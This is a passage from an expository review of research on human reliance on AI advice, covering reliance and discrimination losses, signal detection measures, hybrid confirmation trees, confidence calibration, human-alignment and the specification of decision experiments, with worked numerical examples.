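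People can also meet this definition and still perform poorly, because rejecting the AI's wrong answer and then giving a different wrong answer counts as appropriate reliance. In Fok and Weld's image-sorting example, two people accept every right answer from the AI and reject nearly every wrong one. Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, but one is 82% accurate and the other 55%.

Fok and Weld prefer a *strategy-graded* definition, under which a person should accept the advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would. That expectation depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows only their own track record and the AI's should always follow whichever is better, and so can never outperform both. People may do better if they can recognise particular kinds of cases. For example, photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it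 often fails there.

### Two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategy-graded idea into a set of measurements. They treat the final decision as a choice between two answers: the one the person gave before seeing the AI's advice, H, and the AI's, A. The *reliance level* is how often the person ends up with the AI's answer when the two differ:

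γ = P(final answer = A | A ≠ H).

This leaves out the cases where the two answers agree, because the final answer then can't show which one the person followed.

The framework compares four average scores:

- R_alone, the *better-alone baseline*, is the score from always using the person's first answers or always using the AI's, whichever is higher.
- R is the rational benchmark. The rational agent sees the features of the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the higher expected utility.
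- R_γ is the best possible score at the person's own reliance level. The agent ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is likely to be than the person's, then follows the AI from the top of the list until it has used up the share γ.
- B is the score the person actually gets.

The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − R_γ) / (R − R_alone),

discrimination loss = (R_γ − B) / (R − R_alone).

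Reliance loss is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it. Both are divided by the most that combining the person's and the AI's answers could add to the score of the better one, so a loss of 1 equals that whole gain. An explanation computed from the features and the AI's answer changes neither R nor the best score at any given reliance level, so it can help only by changing how often, or in which cases, the person follows the AI.

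### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 80% of the 60 cases that share a recognisable feature, and in 30% of the other 40.

The rational agent follows the AI in the 60 cases and the person in the 40, so the ideal reliance level is 60%. This gets 48 + 28 = 76 right. Always following the AI gets 48 + 12 = 60 right and never following it gets 40, so the better-alone baseline on these questions is 60.

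Suppose a person follows the AI in 50 of the 60 cases and 30 of the 40, choosing at random within each group. They get 40 + 2 right in the first group and 9 + 7 in the second, for a total of 58. Their reliance level is 80%. The best person at that level would follow the AI in all 60 of the good cases and only 20 of the bad ones, and would get 68 right. The person therefore loses 76 − 68 = 8 answers to reliance and 68 − 58 = 10 to discrimination. Dividing by 76 − 60 = 16 gives losses of 0.5 and 0.625. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the person does worse than someone who always follows the AI.

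Suppose a researcher tests two explanations. Explanation A makes the person more sceptical of the AI in general, and explanation B helps them notice which group a case belongs to.

| | Follows AI in the 60 | Follows AI in the 40 | Reliance level | Right answers | Lost to reliance | Lost to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 60 | 0 | 60% | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60 | 16 | 0 |
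| No explanation | 50 | 30 | 80% | 58 | 8 | 10 |
| Explanation A | 40 | 20 | 60% | 56 | 0 | 20 |
| Explanation B | 58 | 22 | 80% | 66 | 8 | 2 |

Explanation A lowers the reliance level to the ideal, but the score falls. Following the AI instead of one's own judgment gains 0.6 right answers per case in the first group and loses 0.4 in the second. With explanation A, the person stops following the AI in 10 cases from each group, which loses 6 right answers and gains 4. Explanation B leaves the reliance level too high, but the person follows the AI in eight more cases from the first group and eight fewer from the second, which gains 8 right answers.

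Researchers who counted only outcome-graded over-reliance, meaning how many of the AI's wrong answers a person accepts, would wrongly choose explanation A over explanation B. The person accepts 31 of the AI's 40 wrong answers without an explanation, 22 with explanation A, and 27 with explanation B. Even the rational agent accepts 12 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in points because distance from the ideal reliance level can be misleading. If the AI were right 49% of the time in the group of 40, the ideal reliance level would still be 60%, but someone who followed the AI in all 100 cases would lose less than one correct answer.

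### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. They mainly used a rational benchmark that is an upper bound, calculated by matching each case with its recorded outcome. This partly brings back the problem of judging people by the outcome, because an agent who has memorised the outcomes picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it. They therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped into clusters, and report that their conclusions held.

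The clearest result comes from a task that Bansal and colleagues ran alongside their product reviews. Participants answered four-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people follow the AI too readily.

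The reanalysis found that people followed the AI more often than the rational agent would, but this lowered their scores very little, because the best possible score at their reliance level was close to the rational benchmark. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. People beat the better-alone baseline, but only by a small part of the gap between it and the benchmark. None of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss.

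A general warning not to trust the AI too much would therefore have helped little on this task. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people tell when the AI is likely to be right, for example by showing how its recommendations relate to the correct answers. But always knowing which of two LSAT answers is correct amounts to solving the question. Some of the discrimination loss may therefore reflect how hard the questions were, and an explanation might not be able to remove that part.

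In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than people that the better-alone baseline was higher than almost anything people achieved with the AI's help. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than that baseline, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance. They also compared the group that saw a heatmap with the group that was told the AI's accuracy. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that was told the accuracy had a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues think knowing the accuracy helped people judge when the AI would do better than they would. Because the accuracy figure was the same for every review, people could have used it this way only by comparing it with their confidence in their own answer.

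In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked members of the public to predict whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the offender's profile. Others answered before seeing the prediction and could then revise their answer. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that answering first brought people's reliance closer to the ideal but slightly increased their discrimination loss. However, when Guo and colleagues describe their repeat analysis with clusters, they attribute the improvement in reliance to the other group, so it is unclear whether this result holds.

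They also conclude that people did better when they reported a probability of rearrest than when they answered yes or no. Both kinds of answer were scored by the quadratic rule, which explains at least part of the difference. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a score of 0.76 if they report 0.6, but only 0.60 if they have to answer "yes".

### Response bias and discrimination

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the same two problems with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the "signal" is that the AI's advice is right. Let h be the share of right advice that a person follows, and f the share of wrong advice, counting only the cases where the advice contradicts the person's own answer. Then

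d′ = z(h) − z(f),

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. The first number, d′, measures discrimination. It is zero for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, is the *response bias*. It is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it.

Applying these formulas to the 100 disagreements gives the following:

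| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| No explanation | 82% | 78% | 0.15 | −0.83 |
| Explanation A | 63% | 55% | 0.22 | −0.23 |
| Explanation B | 88% | 68% | 0.74 | −0.82 |

Explanation B improves discrimination by both measures, but explanation A raises d′ slightly while doubling the discrimination loss from 10 to 20. The measures can conflict because d′ describes how well a person separates right advice from wrong, whereas discrimination loss is the number of points that perfect sorting would add at the person's reliance level. Someone who follows the AI every time does not distinguish between cases at all, but has no discrimination loss because there is nothing left to sort.

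A person can have a low d′ without making a mistake, because the formula compares their choices with whether the AI was actually right. The rational agent in the example can't get above 1.37 because it can't tell the cases within each group apart. Researchers still need the rational benchmark to know how much discrimination is possible.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how scores can rise mostly through response bias. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Accuracy was 61.8% among those who saw only the AI's overall verdict and 66.9% among those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation.

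The second group followed 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8%, but also 64.6% of the wrong advice, up from 56.2%. The signal detection measure c, which reflects the overall tendency to follow advice, moved from −0.31 to −0.56, while d′, which measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong, rose only from 0.31 to 0.38. Participants saw the advice from the start, so these figures include cases where they would have agreed with the AI anyway. Following the AI every time would have scored 75%.

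Showing the separate verdicts made people follow the AI more when the two verdicts agreed, and had no effect when they differed. But Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so participants may have mistaken agreement within one system for independent confirmation, like the physician who counts the same X-ray twice. Mishra and colleagues did not design the experiment to test that explanation.

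### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues propose not showing people any advice, so that they don't have to judge it. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. This requires people to be good at the task, but not at telling good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues also hope the method will help people keep skills they might lose by relying on an AI.

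They tested the idea on ten datasets from eight earlier studies, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes, predicting rearrest, and judging the hotel and product reviews. The researchers simulated the arrangement by pairing the recorded answers of people who had worked without the AI and calculating what each pair would have decided. On average, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people who received advice, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. It did better on all ten datasets, although the difference on beer reviews was only about 0.3 points.

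The gain comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree. Out of 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A second person, without advice | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
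| The AI, every time | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their first answer, which protected them from the AI's mistakes but made them miss many more of its correct answers.

Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little use of the advice. The averages in the table point mainly to too little use. d′ is almost the same for people with advice (0.43) and the second person (0.48), while c is 0.63 for people with advice and −0.31 for the second person. The last row also shows that letting the AI settle every disagreement would have worked about as well as asking a second person. These comparisons are rough because the averages pool very different tasks. On the hotel reviews, people could have matched the tree just by accepting more of the advice. On the book reviews, where both people and the AI were accurate, they would have needed much better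 discrimination.

A simple model shows why the required discrimination varies so much. If p is the accuracy of each person, q is the accuracy of the AI, and all errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q,

accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh.

When everyone is 80% accurate, the tree reaches 89.6%. To match it, a person with advice and no response bias would have to follow 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, which is a d′ of 1.68. When everyone is 60% accurate, the tree reaches 64.8%, and a d′ of 0.51 is enough to match it. Using the measured values of h and f, the model correctly predicted which approach would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

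In practice, people and AIs often find the same cases hard, so their errors are not independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier paper by the group, treats the correlation between human and AI judgments as critical to how well the method works. On six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

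Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people saw explanations or other information about the AI. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. But in three of those 11, participants had seen an explanation without the AI's prediction, which the tree used. The three conditions in which the tree was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where the second person was little better than chance. Explanations had no consistent effect on discrimination or response bias.

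The tree's main drawback is that it needs a second person for 20% to 49% of cases. An advised person works alone, so part of the tree's advantage may come from the extra human judgment. When the second person was from the least accurate third, people of every skill level did worse in the tree than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior experts, who would then see only the disputed cases.

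### Limits of the framework

To calculate a reliance level, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the AI. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore gave an answer before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also requires comparing final decisions with answers that the AI has not influenced. But committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to change it, and in many workplaces people see the advice from the start.

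Researchers can instead estimate the first answers from a separate group that works without the AI, as Berger and colleagues did for four of their ten datasets. If 60% of that group answers a case correctly, and 80% of people given correct advice do, the advice appears to have persuaded half of those who would have been wrong. This estimates the average effect, but it can't show whether a particular person changed their mind. It also misses switches in opposite directions that cancel out.

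Another limit is that the framework allows only two final answers, the person's and the AI's. This is harmless when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, because there is no third option. On the LSAT questions, however, someone who sees that both answers are wrong could pick another and do better than an agent restricted to those two. For numerical estimates, people often choose a number between their own and the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure for such tasks, the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's number. Guo and colleagues accept that their definition would have to be extended to cover these cases. The misuse penalty already covers them, though it does not separate the two kinds of loss.

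The restriction can also hide the value of combining evidence when the two answers agree. In the rare-disease example, the physician and the AI would each recommend treating nobody. They never disagree, so the reliance level is undefined and the framework measures no gain from combining them, even though the two flags are valuable together. Reporting probabilities would reveal the flags, but the best estimate would usually be a number neither had given.

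The size of each loss depends on which one the researcher corrects first. Guo and colleagues correct discrimination first, which raises the score of the person in the example from 58 to 68, and then correct the reliance level, which adds the last 8. If the researcher instead corrects the reliance level first, and the person follows the AI less often in the way they did with explanation A, the score drops from 58 to 56. Perfect discrimination then adds 20. The total loss is 18 in either order, but the share due to reliance changes from 8 to −2.

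Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other as well. In their order, reliance loss is the loss that would remain if the person sorted the cases perfectly but followed the AI just as often. It does not predict what the person would gain from a warning to follow the AI less. Researchers who want a split that doesn't depend on the order could average the results from both orders, as the Shapley value does for signals. This would assign 3 of the 18 lost answers to reliance and 15 to discrimination.

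## What a confidence score is worth

People who follow an AI in the wrong cases need a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A confidence score of 70% estimates the probability that an answer is right, whereas someone reading a heatmap has to judge that for themselves. Even the uninformed agent, who has nothing to compare a heatmap with, can compare the score with their own accuracy.

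A confidence score, like a heatmap, usually adds nothing for a rational agent who has the AI's inputs, but it can help people who lack some of those inputs or can't work out the probability themselves.

### Calibration and resolution

A score is *calibrated* if the share of right answers at each value of the score equals that value, so that 70% of the answers marked 70% are right. *Resolution* measures how much the share of right answers varies across those values.

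Both are components of the *Brier score*, the average squared error of a probability. Let pₖ be one of the values that the confidence score takes, wₖ the share of answers with that value, qₖ the share of those answers that are right, and ȳ the share of all answers that are right. Among the answers marked pₖ, the average squared error is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Averaging over all the values and rearranging gives

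Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated score. The second is the resolution. The last term depends only on how often the AI is right.

Suppose an AI gets 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions right. A person gets 60% right regardless of the AI's confidence score, and chooses between their own answer and the AI's using only that score. If the score is always 70%, it is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution. The person's best strategy is to follow the AI every time and get 70% right, which they could have done without the score.

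Suppose the score is 90% for half of the questions and 50% for the rest, and is calibrated at both values. The person should follow the AI at 90% and keep their own answer at 50%. Out of 100 questions, they get 45 right by following the AI and 30 right with their own answers, for a total of 75. The AI's overall accuracy is unchanged, but the resolution of its score has risen from zero to 0.04.

A rational agent can get as much value from a badly calibrated score as from a well-calibrated one. If the software displays 99% instead of 90%, and 80% instead of 50%, an agent who knows the joint distribution reads "80%" as 50% and still gets 75% right. A person who takes the numbers at face value follows the AI every time, because even 80% is higher than their own 60%, and gets 70% right. Calibration matters here only because people may not know how to correct the score.

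### Mean-preserving spreads

The score that varies between 90% and 50% is a *mean-preserving spread* of the constant score, because it splits 70% into values that still average 70%. The constant score is a garbling of the varying one, since anyone who sees 90% or 50% can ignore the difference. For calibrated scores and a state with two values, such as right or wrong, Blackwell's theorem implies that one score is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem if and only if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

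This follows from how expected utility depends on belief. Each action's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the state. The best action at any probability is the one with the highest line, so the graph of the best action's expected utility is convex. Splitting a belief into a higher and a lower one that average to the original therefore either raises the average expected utility or leaves it unchanged.

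Resolution is a single number, so it can't always be used to tell which score is more useful. The table shows the best possible share of right answers for people of different abilities, when each person's accuracy is the same at every value of the score.

| Calibrated score | Resolution | Person 40% accurate | Person 60% accurate | Person 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 70% | 70% | 80% |
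| 90% for half, 50% for half | 0.04 | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% for four fifths, 30% for one fifth | 0.04 | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| 100% for the AI's right answers, 0% for its wrong ones | 0.21 | 82% | 88% | 94% |

The two scores with a resolution of 0.04 are both spreads of the constant score, but neither is a spread of the other. The score that drops to 30% helps weaker people avoid the AI's worst answers, while the one that reaches 90% helps the strongest person find answers worth adopting. In a similar example from *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), changing the threshold for medical treatment changes which of two calibrated scores with equal resolution is more useful.

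### When people also have their own confidence

People are surer of some answers than others, so they have to combine the AI's confidence with their own. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) show in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a calibrated score can then lead people away from the best decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient as ill, and assume that people's decisions are *monotone*. A monotone physician who decides that a patient is ill would decide the same if the AI's confidence in illness, the physician's own confidence, or both were higher. They call this behaviour rational, but the rational agent is not always monotone, because a higher score can mean a lower probability of illness.

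They prove that in infinitely many situations, every monotone policy performs worse than the best policy, even though the AI's score is perfectly calibrated and illness becomes more common as the physician's confidence rises. Their smallest construction has six equally large groups of patients. The table uses this construction with illness rates of 20% and 80%.

| Physician's confidence in illness | AI score 40% | AI score 50% | AI score 80% |
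|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% ill | No patients | No patients |
| Medium | 20% ill | 80% ill | No patients |
| High | 80% ill | 20% ill | 80% ill |

Each column averages to its score, so the score is calibrated. The best policy diagnoses illness in the three groups where 80% are ill, and is right for 80% of patients. But at a score of 50%, it diagnoses illness when the physician's confidence is medium and not when it is high, which a monotone physician would never do. The best monotone policy diagnoses illness in both of those groups and is right for 70% of patients. The physician alone or the AI alone would be right for 60%, so the monotone physician gets only half of the possible gain.

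The problem is that the score is calibrated across all the patients who receive it, but not among patients about whom the physician is equally confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a condition they call *human alignment*. Let h be the person's confidence, b the AI's, and Y = 1 if the answer is yes. Alignment is perfect if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

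Some monotone policy is then optimal. If violations of the inequality never exceed α and accuracy is the utility, the best monotone policy is at most 2.5α below the optimum.

One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI's score separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the software would ask for the physician's confidence, combine it with the old score, and display a new score of either 20% or 80%. A physician who followed the new score would be right for 80% of patients. The new score adds no information beyond the old score and the physician's confidence, so all of the gain comes from a smaller misuse penalty.

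Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also looked at data from the art, sarcasm, cities and census tasks. The cities task had the best alignment, and it was the only one where people with the AI's help separated positive from negative cases better than the AI alone. The tasks also differ in other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution until an experiment varies alignment within one task.

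### A test with playing cards

The later experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), used a card game with 703 participants, 302 of whom took part only to supply data for multicalibration. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess.

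Three groups of about 100 people saw the same AI, which was calibrated by design. The experiment varied alignment by changing which cards each group saw. The first group saw a random sample of the pile. The second saw a sample biased towards the AI's confidence, so when the pile had more red cards than that confidence implied, people saw too few of them and were less confident in red as a result. The third group's sample was biased the other way. The largest violation of alignment was 0.06 with random samples, 0.20 with samples biased towards the AI's confidence and 0.10 with samples biased away from it.

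The main outcome was how often the final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was wrong, this rate was at least 0.15 higher in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one. When the first guess was right, it was 0.01 to 0.02 lower in those two groups.

A fourth group saw cards biased towards the AI's original confidence, but with a multicalibrated score. Multicalibration reduced the largest alignment violation from 0.20 to 0.12. The proportion of final guesses that matched the more common colour was only 0.02 higher than in the worst-aligned group, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this difference was weak when the first guess was wrong.

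The gain of 0.02 better indicates what changing a score can achieve, because only the score differed between those two groups. The larger gain of 0.15 comes from comparing people who saw different samples of cards. Biasing the sample towards the AI's confidence also makes the person and the AI more likely to be wrong together, in which case the AI can't correct the person's mistake. In the study, though, the AI disagreed with first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups.

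The theorem does not explain the larger gain either. In an appendix to the preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the accuracy of the best monotone policy and found that it barely differed between groups, while participants' actual accuracy differed more. Alignment therefore hardly changed the best accuracy that monotone participants could reach, and the groups' actual accuracy differed mostly because some groups came closer to that best than others.

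Alignment could also make a good policy easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that under perfect alignment the best policy needs only one cutoff on the AI's score for each level of the person's confidence. With four levels of human confidence and 13 possible scores, a learner has to find four cutoffs instead of the best decision for each of 52 combinations.

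They tested this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four older tasks. Algorithms that looked for cutoffs lost less utility while learning than one that treated every combination separately, except on the census task, where the probability of a positive outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's score. They assumed the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, and their results don't show whether people would also learn faster.

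### What people learn from seeing an AI's confidence

Hegeman and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's probabilities improves people's own probability judgments after the AI is gone. In their preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. The experiment had three phases:

- 100 images, with the true cell type after each judgment
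- 100 images, with the AI's prediction after each judgment
- 180 images with no feedback and no AI, where more accurate probabilities gave a better chance of a $4 bonus

Three groups of 100 participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was about 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy warranted. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over four fifths of the images. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

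The researchers measured overconfidence by fitting the equation

log-odds of a blast = α · (log-odds of the person's judgment) + β.

If α is below 1, people's judgments are more extreme than their knowledge justifies, while β measures a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. At the start, α was about 0.29. If β is zero, only about 65% of the cells that people rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts. The table shows how α and accuracy changed between the first and last phases.

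| Display | AI's calibration error | α at the start | Change in α | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.291 | +0.260 | +0.038 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.275 | +0.002 | +0.030 |
| Category only | Not applicable | 0.285 | +0.045 | +0.026 |

The group that saw the original, badly calibrated probabilities reduced its own calibration error by 0.020, from about 0.063, while the other two groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

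Participants could have improved their calibration either by making all their judgments more cautious or by learning which cells are hard to classify and becoming more cautious about those. A general shift towards 50% changes the numbers but not the information in them, just as displaying 80% instead of 50% leaves the value of a score unchanged for a rational agent. Learning which cells are hard would make the judgments more informative.

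To separate these explanations, Hegeman and colleagues used the fitted equation to recalibrate each person's judgments in each phase, which removes any general shift. The recalibrated judgments from the last phase were a mean-preserving spread of those from the first, but only barely, and the gain was no larger in the groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw only categories. The researchers conclude that participants picked up the AI's general level of caution without learning in which cells caution was warranted. They did not preregister this comparison and made it by inspecting graphs rather than with a statistical test.

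*As Confidence Aligns*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), found a similar general shift in people's self-confidence towards the AI's average confidence. This worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident. A cautious AI can therefore correct overconfidence that a very confident one would reinforce, even if the confident one is better calibrated.

The blood-cell experiment gives little support to the claim that people learn discrimination from uncertainty displays. The resolution of people's judgments rose by 0.010 in the group that saw the original probabilities, 0.006 more than in the category-only group (95% interval −0.003 to 0.014). The data are therefore compatible with a small benefit or none. Longer training or feedback on individual mistakes might do more, since these novices saw only 100 AI predictions in a single session.

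Better calibration alone is therefore not evidence that people have learned to tell cases apart. To show that a display teaches this skill, researchers would need to find that it makes people's recalibrated judgments more informative than showing predictions alone does. Whether a score helps while it is on the screen, as it does in the multiple-choice example, is a separate question.

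## When an experiment can call a decision wrong

The misuse penalty and discrimination loss compare people with a rational agent who knows how every signal relates to the state. Participants have only their prior beliefs and what the researchers tell them. A participant who scores below the agent may have reasoned badly or may have lacked information the agent had.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that a study can attribute a low score to bias only if a rational agent who perfectly perceived what participants saw could have worked out the best decision from it. Like strategy-graded reliance, this standard does not depend on how the case turns out.

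### What participants need to know

To find the best decision, a participant needs to know the actions, the possible states, the scoring rule, the prior and how the signals relate to the states. Suppose a participant in a biopsy experiment sees every test result but never orders a biopsy. They score 0.50 against a benchmark of 0.60, and the researcher concludes that they ignored the test. The table lists each fact the researcher might not have told the participant, with an assumption that would make never ordering a biopsy sensible.

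| Not communicated | What the participant might assume | Why they order no biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | They can order a biopsy later if symptoms appear | Waiting costs little |
| States | Only aggressive cases count as disease, and half of cases are aggressive | A positive result means a probability of only 0.36 |
| Scoring rule | No biopsy scores 0.8, because biopsies are risky | A probability of 0.73 is too low |
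| Prior | One patient in ten has the disease | A positive result means a probability of only 0.31 |
| How signals relate to states | The test is right 55% of the time | A positive result means a probability of only 0.45 |

These participants all score 0.50, as does one who really did ignore the test, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. In a blog post signed "Jessica", Hullman calls this variation "heterogeneity by design", because the researchers create it by leaving people to fill in missing details.

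Some tasks need less explanation. If the screen shows that 73 in 100 patients with this result have the disease, participants don't need the prior. Researchers can also show labelled examples, or reveal the right answer after each case, instead of describing the joint distribution. The benchmark should then be the score of an agent who learns from the same examples.

An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), describes an imaginary study of parole decisions. Participants see a defendant's features, an AI's prediction and "the model's confidence in its prediction". Some also see a LIME explanation. The researchers tell participants that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often defendants reoffend, and give them no feedback. Participants who see the explanation follow more of the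 AI's wrong predictions, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

Hullman and colleagues reject this conclusion for two reasons. The first is that the confidence score is the probability of a correct prediction given the features, but not given the prediction as well. This objection is weak because the two probabilities are equal if the features determine the prediction. The second, better reason is that the wording is ambiguous. A participant who reads "90%" can't tell whether it describes this defendant or the AI's predictions in general, and the best decision may depend on which it is.

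When a study does supply enough information, Hullman and colleagues can divide a participant's shortfall into four losses:

- *prior loss*, from starting with the wrong prior
- *receiver loss*, from misreading the signal
- *updating loss*, from departing from Bayes' rule
- *optimization loss*, from choosing a worse action than one's beliefs support

Misunderstood instructions can cause any of the four, so an experiment that tests for a particular bias also tests whether participants understood the task.

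Even with good instructions, researchers can misjudge decisions if they score the answers with a different rule from the one participants were given. Suppose they pay participants 0.8 for no biopsy, which makes never ordering one the best policy, and then report accuracy. A participant who maximizes their pay is right for 60% of patients, while one who follows the test is right for 80%, so the participant who decided better under the payment rule looks worse. This problem does not arise if participants report probabilities under a strictly proper rule, because researchers can apply other rules to those reports later.

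### How often studies meet the standard

Hullman and Kale checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from an existing survey of work published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt only with matters such as perceived fairness or taste in music, for which there is no right answer. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Hullman and colleagues sorted them as follows:

| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies | Share of 39 |
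|---|---|---|
| In every condition | 7 | 18% |
| In some conditions | 3 | 8% |
| Unclear from the published report | 4 | 10% |
| No | 25 | 64% |

The published paper's main figure, 10 of 39 studies (26%), combines the first two rows. The first version reported 6 of 35 (17%) after excluding 11 studies instead of seven, including some that only aimed to describe what people do. The share of studies that met the standard in every condition is close to 17%, so the apparent increase may come partly from counting studies that met it in only some conditions.

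Only seven of the 39 studies clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers, and 25 clearly did not. Even studies that gave enough information rarely compared people with the best attainable score. Some treated 100% accuracy as possible when a rational agent would not have reached it. Others told participants how accurate the AI had been on earlier data, then showed them cases where its accuracy was different.

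The coding involved judgment. Hullman and Kale divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, instead of both coding every study. The sample is also weak evidence about research since 2021.

A study that fails the test can still show that an explanation changed people's accuracy if it assigned participants at random, but it can't show that people without the explanation decided badly. The failure therefore affects many claims about why explanations fail, but not the average effects in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, the researchers did not tell people who saw only the AI's label how accurate the AI was, so those people's reluctance to follow it is not in itself evidence of bias.

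Hullman points out that when similar studies disagree, full specification also lets researchers trace the difference to a particular part of the decision problem, such as the prior or the scoring rule.

### A benchmark for charts

In an earlier paper from the same group, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) calculate what a rational agent could achieve in experiments on charts. Before a study, they check whether the gap between baseline and benchmark leaves room for a display to help. Afterwards, they use a third score to explain why people fell short.

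The third score, R_B, is what a rational agent would achieve after seeing only the participants' answers. Writing B for participants' actual score, R_V for the benchmark and Δ for the value of information, Wu and colleagues define

belief loss = (R_V − R_B) / Δ,

optimization loss = (R_B − B) / Δ.

Belief loss measures information that is missing from people's answers. Optimization loss measures information that is in their answers but that they used badly. This optimization loss is broader than the one in the list above because it includes mistakes in updating beliefs.

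In the biopsy example, Δ is 0.10. For the physician who misreads one test sheet in four, B and R_B are both 0.525, so the belief loss is 0.75 and the optimization loss is zero. This physician needs a more readable sheet. For the physician who has the meaning of the results backwards, B is 0.30 and R_B is 0.60, so the belief loss is zero and the optimization loss is 3. This physician needs to know what the results mean.

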